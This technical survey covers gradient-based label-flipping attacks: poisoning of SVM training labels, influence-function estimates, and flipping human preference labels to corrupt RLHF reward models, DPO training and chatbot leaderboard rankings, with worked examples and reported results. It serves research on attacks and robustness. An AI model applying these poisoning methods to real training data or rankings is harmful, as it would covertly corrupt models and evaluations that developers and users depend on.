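# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on discrete labels, rankings and preference data

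## Why a gradient does not say which label to flip

In a gradient-based adversarial attack, the attacker uses derivatives to compute how a machine learning model's error responds to small changes in some quantity they control, then makes the changes that raise the error fastest. The best-known attacks alter the pixels of an image. Related research applies the same mathematics to data made of fixed alternatives, such as the class label on a training example, a vote between two chatbots, or a human judgment that response A is better than response B. These cannot change by a small amount, so the attacker can only flip a label or preference to its opposite.

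The source of preference data makes it attractive to attackers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that developers commonly gather preferences over the internet from people they cannot identify. Preferences are also subjective, so there is no correct answer to check a suspicious one against, and a flipped preference looks like a sincere but unusual one.

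### The continuous case: changing an image

Training adjusts an image classifier's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which grows as the model's answer on input $x$ gets further from the correct label $y$. An attacker can instead hold $\theta$ fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to $x$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker has altered so that the trained model answers wrongly.

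Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the standard procedure. The attacker first fixes a set $S$ of allowed changes, for instance all those that move no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. A one-step attack moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. Projected gradient ascent takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

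$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves any pixel value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and tiny changes to all of them in the harmful direction can add up to a wrong answer that a person looking at the image would not suspect. The method is also dependable: when Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers.

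Gradient attacks on images work well because the attacker can change a pixel slightly, the loss changes smoothly with the pixel, and the model stays fixed. None of these conditions holds for an attack on training labels.

### Three obstacles

Data poisoning means changing training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. In their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call attacks that modify only the labels label-flip poisoning. An attacker with a budget of $K$ can flip at most $K$ labels and must choose which ones.

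A label is either $-1$ or $+1$, but a derivative taken at $-1$ describes what would happen at a value like $-0.99$, which no annotator can enter. Without a derivative to follow, the attacker has to search through subsets of labels, and there are too many to try. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate the search time for a similar problem, dropping data points instead of flipping them. Choosing 4 points out of 400 allows about 1.05 billion combinations, so at one second per analysis the search takes more than 33 years. Cinà and colleagues note that finding the best flips against a support vector machine, a classic type of classifier, is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time.

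The attacker's goal also changes in jumps, whether it is the number of errors, the rank of a product, or which of two responses a model prefers. Wu and colleagues study an attacker who wants to maximize the number of other outcomes $x_i$ that score no higher than a target outcome $c$. This count changes only when the score of $c$ crosses that of another outcome, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the crossings. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the count with a smooth surrogate objective, the target's score minus the average score of the others. However, a flip that further lowers the score of an outcome already below $c$ improves the surrogate without increasing the count.

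Finally, training lies between the data and the goal. Changing a pixel changes the model's answer directly, whereas a flipped label has no effect at all until somebody trains a model on it. The attacker has to predict the outcome of that training. This makes the attack a bilevel problem, an optimization whose objective depends on the result of another one. Let $u_i = 1$ if the attacker flips label $i$ and $u_i = 0$ otherwise. Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$ with its original label and $\bar\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss with the opposite label. The problem is then

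$$\max_{u \in \{0,1\}^n} F(\theta^*(u)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i u_i \le K,$$

$$\theta^*(u) = \arg\min_\theta J(\theta,u), \qquad J(\theta, u) = \sum_{i=1}^n \big[(1-u_i)\,\ell_i(\theta) + u_i\,\bar\ell_i(\theta)\big].$$

The upper line represents the attacker's choice, where $F$ is the attacker's goal or a surrogate for it, and the lower line represents the victim's training run.

An attacker can choose which labels to flip without computing a gradient through training. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses a greedy search, which retrains the model for every possible single flip, keeps the flip that does the most damage, and repeats. With 100 training points and 20 flips, this takes 1,810 training runs, whereas trying every set of 20 flips would take roughly $5 \times 10^{20}$. On three small datasets, the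 attack multiplied a linear classifier's error by between 2.8 and 6.0. But the number of runs grows with the data, and 50,000 labels and 100 flips would require about five million, which is impractical if each run takes even an hour.

### Differentiating through training

There is a cheaper way to predict what a retrained model will look like. Let $u_i$ take values between 0 and 1, so that example $i$ carries a little of its old label and a little of the new one. This step is a relaxation: a discrete variable may now take values in between, and continuous methods apply. At the end of training the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero, and it has to stay zero as $u$ varies and the trained parameters follow:

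$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta^*(u), u) = 0 \quad \text{for every } u.$$

Differentiate this condition with respect to $u_i$. The variable enters twice, once through $\theta^*$ and once directly, so

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{du_i} + \frac{\partial}{\partial u_i}\nabla_\theta J = 0, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{du_i} = -H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta \bar\ell_i - \nabla_\theta \ell_i\big).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ with respect to the parameters, and the bracket is the mixed derivative, taken once in the parameters and once in the label. This technique, called implicit differentiation, uses the condition that the training gradient is zero to compute how the trained parameters respond to a small change in the data. The bracket is the push that a flip exerts on the parameters, and $H^{-1}$ converts that push into a displacement. The displacement is small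 in directions where the rest of the data constrain the parameters tightly, because the curvature there is high, and much larger for the same push in directions that few examples constrain.

The chain rule then gives the estimated gain of each flip,

$$g_i = \nabla_\theta F^{\top}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{du_i}.$$

An influence estimate is a first-order prediction of the effect of changing or removing one training example, made without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea from robust statistics into modern machine learning. They note that it also covers discrete label changes, since the attacker can shift weight smoothly from the old example to the new one, but they did not test attacks on discrete data.

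$H^{-1}$ is hard to compute for large models. Koh and Liang write that forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $n$ examples and $p$ parameters. Their model for recognizing handwritten digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries and fits on a laptop. With a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries, and just storing it takes about four exabytes at four bytes per entry.

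Multiplying $H$ by a vector takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, and an iterative solver can use such products to find the single vector $s = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta F$ without the whole matrix. Scoring each candidate flip then takes one inner product, $g_i = -s^\top(\nabla_\theta \bar\ell_i - \nabla_\theta \ell_i)$. But Wu and colleagues tried such a solver on their reward models and found that it either took very long or produced weak attacks.

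Most current work therefore replaces the Hessian with something easier to invert. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, examine the usual series of approximations, which ignore the curvature of the network itself, treat each layer as independent of the others, and split each layer's matrix into two small factors. In small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, approximations closer to the true Hessian consistently gave better influence estimates. Kreer (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, drops the inverse and estimates influence from random samples of parameters near the trained ones, a method that scales to billions of parameters. *LoRIF* (2026) identifies a separate bottleneck in storing or recomputing the gradient of every training example.

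The derivation also assumes conditions that neural networks don't meet. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) states that $J$ must be strictly convex, with a single lowest point and upward curvature in every direction. A deep network has flat directions, and in those $H$ has no inverse. The common fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Damping also changes the answer, since a direction with curvature 0.001 multiplies a push by 1,000 without damping but by about 91 with $\lambda = 0.01$. Even so, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss when they removed single examples from the training set of a small network that had not fully converged.

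An attacker with enough computing power can avoid the zero-gradient condition by applying the chain rule backwards through the whole of training, which is a long sequence of differentiable steps. A naive implementation needs terabytes of storage even for a toy digit classifier. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by storing a few checkpoints and replaying the steps between them. With 1,000 training steps split into tenths, the method needs about 30 stored states and the work of about four training runs. It computes exact gradients and scales to models with billions of parameters. With standard training routines, however, the gradients were often infinite and therefore useless, because the final model responds so erratically to its training set-up. Engstrom and colleagues had to make training smoother before the gradients helped.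 Their poisoning attack then cut accuracy on a standard image benchmark from 92 to 78 percent, while the best earlier attack had only cut it to 91. Even an exact gradient describes only the effect of infinitesimal changes, so it can be a poor guide to larger ones, such as flipping a label.

### Preferences as training data

Comparisons need a model that turns them into scores. In the Bradley-Terry model each outcome $a$ has a score $R(a)$, and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is the logistic function of their score difference:

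$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(R(a) - R(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give 50 percent and a gap of 2 gives about 88 percent. Write $d = R(a) - R(b)$ for the gap, and let the label $o$ be 0 if the annotator preferred $a$ and 1 if the annotator preferred $b$. Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood means minimizing, over all comparisons, the sum of

$$\ell = -(1-o)\log\sigma(d) - o\log\sigma(-d).$$

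Since $\log\sigma(-d) = \log\sigma(d) - d$, this simplifies to

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(d) + o\,d.$$

The second form shows that, at fixed parameters, the loss is linear in the label. Moving $o$ from 0 to 1 adds exactly $d$ to the loss and $\nabla_\theta d$ to its gradient, and half a flip adds half as much. So letting the label take values between 0 and 1 introduces no error of its own, and the derivative with respect to the label is correct over the whole range. The error comes from retraining, because the curvature and gradients change as the parameters do, but the estimate still uses their old values.

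A reward model is a model trained on comparisons to score outcomes, usually a neural network in the role of $R$. For a chatbot the outcome is a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ (here $y$ is a piece of text, no longer a class label). If annotators preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the reward model $r$ minimizes the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, which is the loss above with the winner written first. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains a policy against this reward model. The policy $\pi$ is the language model, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses, and the objective is

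$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big).$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the language model as it was before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In RLHF, a preference label that an attacker flips passes through two rounds of training before it affects the chatbot's behaviour.

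Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, removes one of them by training the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of the RLHF objective, in which the best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward:

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

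The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and it is far too expensive to compute, since it runs over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy alone, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents in the same way:

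$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimization (DPO) on language models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as effective as the RLHF method they compared it with. The gradient of the DPO loss pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, more strongly when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Flipping the label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$. By the identity used above, at given parameters this shifts the training gradient by a vector that does not depend on how confident the model was.

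### Choosing K flips when effects add up

With an estimated gain $g_i$ for every label, the attacker can replace the true goal by its linear approximation:

$$F(\theta^*(u)) \approx F(\theta^*(0)) + \sum_i g_i u_i.$$

Sorting the labels by gain now replaces the search over billions of subsets. The best choice within the budget is to flip the $K$ labels with the largest gains, leaving out any whose gain is negative. Any other selection either omits a label with a larger gain in favour of one with a smaller gain, includes a harmful flip, or leaves part of the budget unspent on a helpful one. Correcting any of these gives a selection that is at least as good. Allowing fractional flips would not help, because shifting part of a flip from a better label to a worse one never increases the total gain.

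Broderick and colleagues use this argument for dropped data points, and they add a safeguard that requires only one more run of the real analysis, with the selected points removed. The best possible selection would change the result at least as much as this rerun does, so the rerun gives a guaranteed lower bound on the damage. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, apply the procedure to Bradley-Terry scores. They treat each vote as having a weight of 1, estimate the effect of lowering it to 0, drop the votes whose removal is estimated to do the most damage, and refit the scores exactly. A reversal in the refitted scores is certain, but failing to find one proves little because the linear estimate may have picked the wrong votes.

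The influence-function approximation treats the effect of a group as the sum of individual effects. This fails for a cluster of similar examples, because removing one changes little while the others remain, but removing them all changes a lot. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured the error by deleting groups of between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training data from logistic regression models and retraining. The estimates ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but their size could be far off and was mostly too small. An attacker needs only the right order to choose which labels to flip, but needs the right size to know how many flips will suffice.

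### One hundred comparisons

The smallest possible ranking makes the second kind of failure visible. Two systems, A and B, have met 100 times, and A has won 70. There is one parameter, the score gap $d$ between them, and the Bradley-Terry fit sets $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, which gives

$$d = \ln\frac{70}{30} = 0.847.$$

The linear estimate predicts that an attacker must flip 18 of A's wins to put B on top. The curvature of the loss is $100 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 21$ and each flip adds exactly 1 to the gradient, so by the implicit formula each flip lowers the gap by $1/21 = 0.0476$. Differentiating the gap, $\log(70/30)$, directly gives the same slope, $1/70 + 1/30$. The gap starts at 0.847, and $0.847 / 0.0476 = 17.8$, which rounds up to 18.

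After 18 flips, B still trails 48 to 52, and the gap is $\ln(52/48) = 0.080$. Two more flips produce a tie, and B takes the lead only on the twenty-first flip.

| Flips | Record, A to B | Predicted gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 to 30 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 10 | 60 to 40 | 0.371 | 0.405 |
| 18 | 52 to 48 | −0.010 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 50 to 50 | −0.105 | 0 |
| 21 | 49 to 51 | −0.153 | −0.040 |

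The whole error comes from the refit, since the problem is convex and noise-free and the loss is exactly linear in each label. As the record evens out, the curvature rises from 21 to 25, and the amount each flip moves the gap falls from 0.048 at the start to 0.040 near the tie. Recomputing the slope partway removes most of the error. After 10 flips, the new slope gives an estimate of 9.7 more flips to reach the tie, or 19.7 in total, compared with a true value of 20.

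For deletions, the linear estimate errs in the opposite direction. Deleting one win for A initially lowers the gap by only $1/70$, which predicts a reversal after 60 deletions. In fact 41 are enough, because each remaining win has more effect on the gap as others are deleted. This matches the underestimates Koh and colleagues found when they deleted groups. On the same hundred votes, an attacker or auditor who relied on the linear estimate alone would therefore underestimate the number of flips needed for a reversal and overestimate the number of deletions.

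The example also shows why the attacker needs a surrogate. "B ranks above A" is false at the start and stays false through the first 20 flips, so its derivative at the start is zero. The score gap falls with every flip, so the attacker can use it as the surrogate.

### Three ways forward

Attackers have dealt with this in broadly three ways. One is to relax the labels and then round. Wu and colleagues let each label change take any value between $-1$ and $+1$ and follow the gradient of their surrogate. They then round the relaxed solution back to permitted discrete values by keeping the changes of largest magnitude, as many as the budget allows, and making each a full flip. Relaxed labels have a longer history with support vector machines. Rounding always produces a permitted attack, but the attack may not be effective. If the relaxed optimum spreads half-flips over forty labels and the budget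 is twenty flips, rounding has to discard half of the changes, which may have worked only in combination.

Another way is to use the gradient to guide a search. The attacker uses the gradient estimate to choose a short list of promising flips, tests them by actually retraining or refitting the model, and recomputes the estimate from the new position, as in the step from 17.8 to 19.7 above. This keeps the labels discrete throughout but requires additional training runs. The search can also stop at a set of flips that no single exchange improves, even though a quite different set would do better. Wu and colleagues found that simple rules that flip the comparisons most similar to the target, without computing a gradient through the training, often did about as well as both approaches and sometimes much better.

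The remaining approach is to exploit exact structure where the problem has it. The Bradley-Terry loss is linear in its labels and convex in its scores, and in DPO a flip changes the gradient in an especially simple way. With enough such structure, standard solvers can solve or bound the problem of choosing flips, and the attacker no longer has to rely on a derivative taken far from where the flips will lead. These results hold only for the loss and model class that supply the structure.

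## Flipping the training labels of a support vector machine

Research on label flips as an attack began with the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose training problem is simple enough to show exactly how each label affects the result. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM. Their heuristic generated many candidate sets of flips and kept the one that raised the test error most. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) formulated the choice of flips as a bilevel problem and derived an attack from it. Members of both teams later compared four attacks in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015).

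The attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible across all inputs, not on a particular one. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm completely, and all labels are equally hard to flip. Cinà and colleagues call this a white-box setting and consider it useful for worst-case analysis, though often unrealistic. Access to labels is easier to get than such complete knowledge. In a collaborative spam filter, for instance, anyone with an account can mark messages as spam or not spam.

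### How an SVM depends on its labels

An SVM computes a score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ and predicts the class $+1$ or $-1$ from its sign. Training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\,1 - y_i f(x_i)\big).$$

The second term is the hinge loss. It is zero for a point on the correct side of the boundary whose score has an absolute value of at least 1, and otherwise it grows linearly as the score moves toward the wrong side. The constant $C$ sets the weight of this loss relative to keeping $w$ small, which corresponds to a wide margin around the boundary.

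The solution is a weighted vote of the training points,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i y_i\, k(x_i, x) + b, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0,$$

where the kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are. The linear kernel is the ordinary inner product and gives a straight boundary. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x,x') = e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2}$, equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance, so the boundary can curve.

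The weights sort the training points into three groups:

- Reserve points have $y_i f(x_i) > 1$ and weight 0. Deleting one changes nothing.
- Margin points have $y_i f(x_i) = 1$ exactly, with a weight that is normally between 0 and $C$.
- Error points have $y_i f(x_i) < 1$ and the full weight $C$. Some of them still lie on the correct side of the boundary.

Write $y$ for the original labels, $z$ for the labels after the attack, and $f_z$ for the SVM trained on $z$. With a budget of $K$ flips the attacker solves

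$$\max_{z \in \{-1,+1\}^n} V(z) = \tfrac12\|w_z\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\,1 - y_i f_z(x_i)\big), \qquad \text{with at most } K \text{ labels } z_i \ne y_i.$$

The attacker wants errors on clean data, so the loss uses the original labels, and the hinge loss replaces the error count. The problem is NP-hard. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried exhaustive search, but choosing 20 flips among 300 labels allows more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, and they stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation.

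### alfa: alternating between flips and classifier

The 2012 attack, alfa (adversarial label flip attack), replaces $V$ with an objective that is easier to optimize. The attacker looks for labels that give the original classifier a high loss and the retrained classifier a low one. A classifier that fits such labels well must differ a lot from the original, so it should do badly on the original labels.

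Let $q_i = 1$ if the attacker flips label $i$ and 0 otherwise. Let $\xi_i$ and $\bar\xi_i$ be the original classifier's hinge loss on point $i$ with its own label and with the opposite one, and let $\epsilon_i$ and $\bar\epsilon_i$ be the same two losses for the new classifier. The attacker minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \big[(1-q_i)(\epsilon_i - \xi_i) + q_i(\bar\epsilon_i - \bar\xi_i)\big]$$

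over both the classifier and the indicators, after relaxing each $q_i$ to any value between 0 and 1. With $q$ fixed, this is a quadratic program, namely ordinary SVM training on a doubled dataset in which each point appears once with each label, weighted $1-q_i$ and $q_i$. With the classifier fixed, it is a linear program in $q$. The attacker alternates between the two until nothing changes, then flips the $K$ labels with the largest $q_i$. In the 2012 experiments this usually took 5 to 10 rounds, or about three seconds for 300 training points.

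The relaxation does little harm here. In the linear program, the gain from flipping label $i$ is $(\bar\xi_i - \xi_i) - (\bar\epsilon_i - \epsilon_i)$, and the gains add up, so apart from ties the solution flips each label fully or not at all, without any rounding. The weak point is the alternation, which can settle on a set of flips far from the best one even though each half of a round is optimal given the other half.

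The algorithm starts with the new classifier's losses at zero, so the gain in the first round is $\bar\xi_i - \xi_i$, which is largest for points that the original classifier gets right by the widest margin. The first round therefore picks nearly the same labels as farthest-first, a simple baseline that flips the labels farthest from the boundary. Later rounds account for retraining and favour points whose scores have moved furthest towards the wrong side.

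### alfa-cr: following a gradient in the labels

The second attack, alfa-cr ("continuous relaxation"), uses the objective $V$ again and lets the labels take real values. The attacker retrains the SVM after each step of projected gradient ascent on $V$. At regular intervals, the attacker ranks the labels by how far they are from their original values in the best relaxed solution found so far. The first time, the attacker flips the top label completely and resets all the others. The second time, the attacker flips the top two and resets the rest, and so on until the budget is used up.

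The gradient comes from implicit differentiation, applied to the conditions that define the SVM solution. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, had used a similar calculation for an attacker who adds new training points. Margin points satisfy $z_i f_z(x_i) = 1$, and the weights satisfy $\sum_i z_i\alpha_i = 0$. If both remain true while one label $z_\ell$ changes slightly, then

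$$\begin{bmatrix} Q_{ss} & z_s \\ z_s^\top & 0 \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} \partial \alpha_s/\partial z_\ell \\ \partial b/\partial z_\ell \end{bmatrix}
= -\begin{bmatrix} \alpha_\ell\,(z_s \circ k_{s\ell}) + f_z(x_\ell)\,e_\ell \\ \alpha_\ell \end{bmatrix}.$$

The subscript $s$ indexes the margin points, and $\circ$ is the entrywise product. The matrix $Q_{ss}$ has entries $z_i z_j k(x_i,x_j)$, and $k_{s\ell}$ contains the similarities between the margin points and point $\ell$. The entries of $e_\ell$ are all zero, except for a 1 in the position of point $\ell$ if $\ell$ is a margin point. The system has one unknown per margin point plus one for $b$, so with a few hundred training points it is small enough to solve directly.

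This calculation holds all other weights fixed, with reserve points at 0 and error points at $C$. It is correct only while every point stays in its group. A reserve point's weight starts to grow when the point reaches the margin, and a margin point's weight stops growing when it reaches $C$. Each such change of group alters the size of the linear system and makes the derivative jump. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues therefore recompute the solution and the groups after every gradient step. This keeps the gradient correct for the next small step, but a complete flip moves a label by 2 and can cause several changes of group.

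### A flip that the gradient misses

If $\ell$ is a reserve point, then $\alpha_\ell = 0$ and $e_\ell = 0$, so the right-hand side of the formula is zero. The derivative of $V$ with respect to the point's label is also zero, however much damage a full flip would do.

Four points on a line, at $-3$, $-1$, $1$ and $3$, are enough to show this. The first two have label $-1$ and the last two have label $+1$. Training with a linear kernel and $C = 1$ gives the classifier $f(x) = x$. The inner points are margin points with weight 0.5, and the outer points are reserve points.

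| Label flipped | Initial slope of $V$ | Classifier after retraining | $V$ | Errors on original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $f(x) = x$ | 0.5 | 0 of 4 |
| Point at 1 | 0.5 | $f(x) = x - 2$ | 2.5 | 1 of 4 |
| Point at 3 | 0 | $f(x) = -1$ everywhere | 4 | 2 of 4 |

The gradient ranks the inner point as the better one to flip, but flipping the outer one does more damage. After that flip, the SVM predicts $-1$ for every input. The flipped point now has positive weight, and the point at 1 has become an error point, so the initial grouping of the points no longer applies.

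Even for the inner point, the first small step is misleading because it moves the boundary in the opposite direction from a full flip. A margin point must satisfy $z_i f_z(x_i) = 1$, so if the attacker lowers its label from 1 to 0.9, its score must rise to $1/0.9 = 1.11$. The boundary then moves away from the point, from 0 to about $-0.05$, whereas a full flip moves it to 2. The small step raises $V$ only because $\|w\|$ increases. At a label of about 0.64, the point's weight reaches $C$, and below that a different linear system applies.

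The problem comes from where the relaxation puts the label. In alfa, a half-flipped point is a mixture of a correctly labelled copy and a wrongly labelled one, and the training loss is linear in the mixture. In alfa-cr, the fractional label is inside the hinge loss, where a label of smaller magnitude requires a score of larger magnitude to bring the loss to zero.

### Two attacks without a gradient

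The remaining two attacks keep the labels discrete and retrain the SVM to see what a set of flips does. The attack alfa-tilt is a revised version of the 2011 heuristic. For each candidate set the attacker draws a random hyperplane and gives every training point the value

$$v_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{C} - \beta_1 s_i - \beta_2 r_i,$$

where $s_i$ measures how well the original SVM classifies the point and $r_i$ how well the random hyperplane does, both scaled to a maximum of 1. The attacker flips the $K$ points with the lowest values. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues set both $\beta$ parameters to 0.1, so the first term dominates and the reserve points generally go first. These are the points for which the alfa-cr gradient is zero. The random hyperplane coordinates the flips in the two classes, so that they turn the boundary in a common direction instead of cancelling out.

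After retraining on each candidate set, the attacker measures the angle between the old $w$ and the new one and keeps the set that turned it most. The angle serves as a surrogate for test error, and the argument for it assumes that the data are spread uniformly in the feature space. (The printed objective maximizes the cosine of the angle, which would select the smallest turn. The surrounding text makes clear that the largest is meant.)

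The fourth attack, correlated clusters, accounts for flips that have little effect alone but a large effect together. The attacker starts from several random single flips, tries out random additions to each by retraining, and makes the addition that increases the error most. The attacker keeps only a small population of sets, dropping the worst as new ones are added. When a set exceeds the allowed number of flips, the attacker reverses the flip whose removal lowers the error least. The search counts actual errors against the original training labels, so it needs neither a derivative nor a surrogate, but it requires many training runs. The algorithm tests about $K$ random changes for each new set and runs for at least $K$ rounds, so 20 flips take at least about 400 trainings.

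### Twenty flips among two hundred labels

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues first tried the attacks on two artificial two-dimensional datasets, one separable by a straight line and one by a parabola. They trained SVMs on 200 points with $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, flipped 20 labels, and measured the error on 800 other points. They compared the four attacks with three baselines. Farthest-first flips the labels of the 20 points farthest from the boundary, nearest-first flips those of the 20 closest to it, and the random baseline keeps the best of ten random draws. The table gives the test error in percent.

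| Strategy | Linear kernel, straight data | RBF kernel, straight data | Linear kernel, parabolic data | RBF kernel, parabolic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.25 | 2.25 | 25.5 | 2.5 |
| alfa | 4.875 | 10.375 | 27.5 | 14.625 |
| alfa-cr | 8 | 14.5 | 26.875 | 13.125 |
| alfa-tilt | 5.125 | 16.375 | 25 | 8.625 |
| Correlated clusters | 10 | 11.875 | 27.5 | 21.75 |
| Farthest-first | 4.875 | 2.375 | 26.75 | 2.875 |
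| Nearest-first | 4.125 | 6.25 | 25 | 6 |
| Random, best of ten | 5.5 | 5.5 | 25.75 | 5.875 |

The worst case is the RBF kernel on the parabolic data, where the correlated clusters attack raised the error on the 800 test points from 2.5 to 21.75 percent. Random flips with the same budget raised it to only 5.875 percent. The linear kernel's results on the parabolic data are of little use for judging the attacks, because a straight boundary misclassifies a quarter of those points even without an attack.

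Neither relaxation nor search was better in every case. The gradient attack, alfa-cr, beat correlated clusters on the straight data with the RBF kernel, 14.5 to 11.875 percent, but clearly lost to it in the worst case above. Alfa-cr did better than one might expect given how many labels start with a derivative of zero. Retraining after every step probably explains part of this, since reserve points acquire a gradient once the moving boundary brings them to the margin. But each kind of data was tested with only one small training set, and differences of two or three points between attacks may not hold up on another sample.

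### Results on real data

In their 2012 experiments, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert measured how many labels an attacker must flip before the SVM does no better than random guessing. They used ten public datasets and repeated each run 60 times on balanced test sets. Averaging their results over the ten datasets, for 200 training points, gives the following shares of flipped labels.

| Strategy | Linear kernel | RBF kernel |
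|---|---|---|
| alfa | 27% | 11% |
| Farthest-first | 28% | 17% |
| Random | 42% | 27% |
| Nearest-first | 71% | 63% |

With the RBF kernel, alfa needed the fewest flips on every dataset. With the linear kernel, its extra optimization gave almost no advantage over farthest-first, which needed fewer flips on four of the ten datasets and tied on a fifth. The RBF figure also depends on the amount of data, rising from 8 percent with 100 training points to 13 percent with 300. These results don't justify extrapolating to a training set of a million.

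At large budgets, farthest-first pushed the error well above 50 percent on some datasets, so the defender could recover a useful classifier by reversing every prediction. Alfa's alternating procedure takes the retrained classifier into account, and the error under alfa stayed near 50 percent.

In 2015 the larger team tested all seven strategies on five public datasets (dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice), with 500 training and 500 test points each. This time they chose $C$ and $\gamma$ by cross-validation. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues report error curves for up to 20 percent flipped labels. At that level the four attacks came close to 50 percent error, while the baselines barely reached 30 percent. Search by retraining was strongest on dna and seismic, where correlated clusters brought the RBF classifier to almost 50 percent error. On acoustic and ijcnn1, alfa and alfa-tilt achieved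 similar results with far less computation. The team does not single out the gradient attack on any dataset.

The two studies report different results for farthest-first against the RBF kernel. It was the second-best strategy in the 2012 study, but in the 2015 study it worked well only against linear SVMs. The tuned parameters may explain the difference, though neither paper tests this.

According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2017 that projected gradient ascent on the labels also works against linear models the attacker cannot inspect, including SVMs and logistic regression.

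### Bounded kernels and corrected kernels

Christmann and Steinwart proved in 2004 that under certain conditions, such as a bounded kernel, a small contamination of the training data has only a bounded influence on SVM-like classifiers. This suggested a defense using the RBF kernel, which never exceeds 1, rather than the linear kernel, which is unbounded. On the straight data, however, the four attacks raised the error from 2.25 percent to between 10 and 16 percent with the RBF kernel, compared with between 5 and 10 percent with the linear kernel, which started at the same error.

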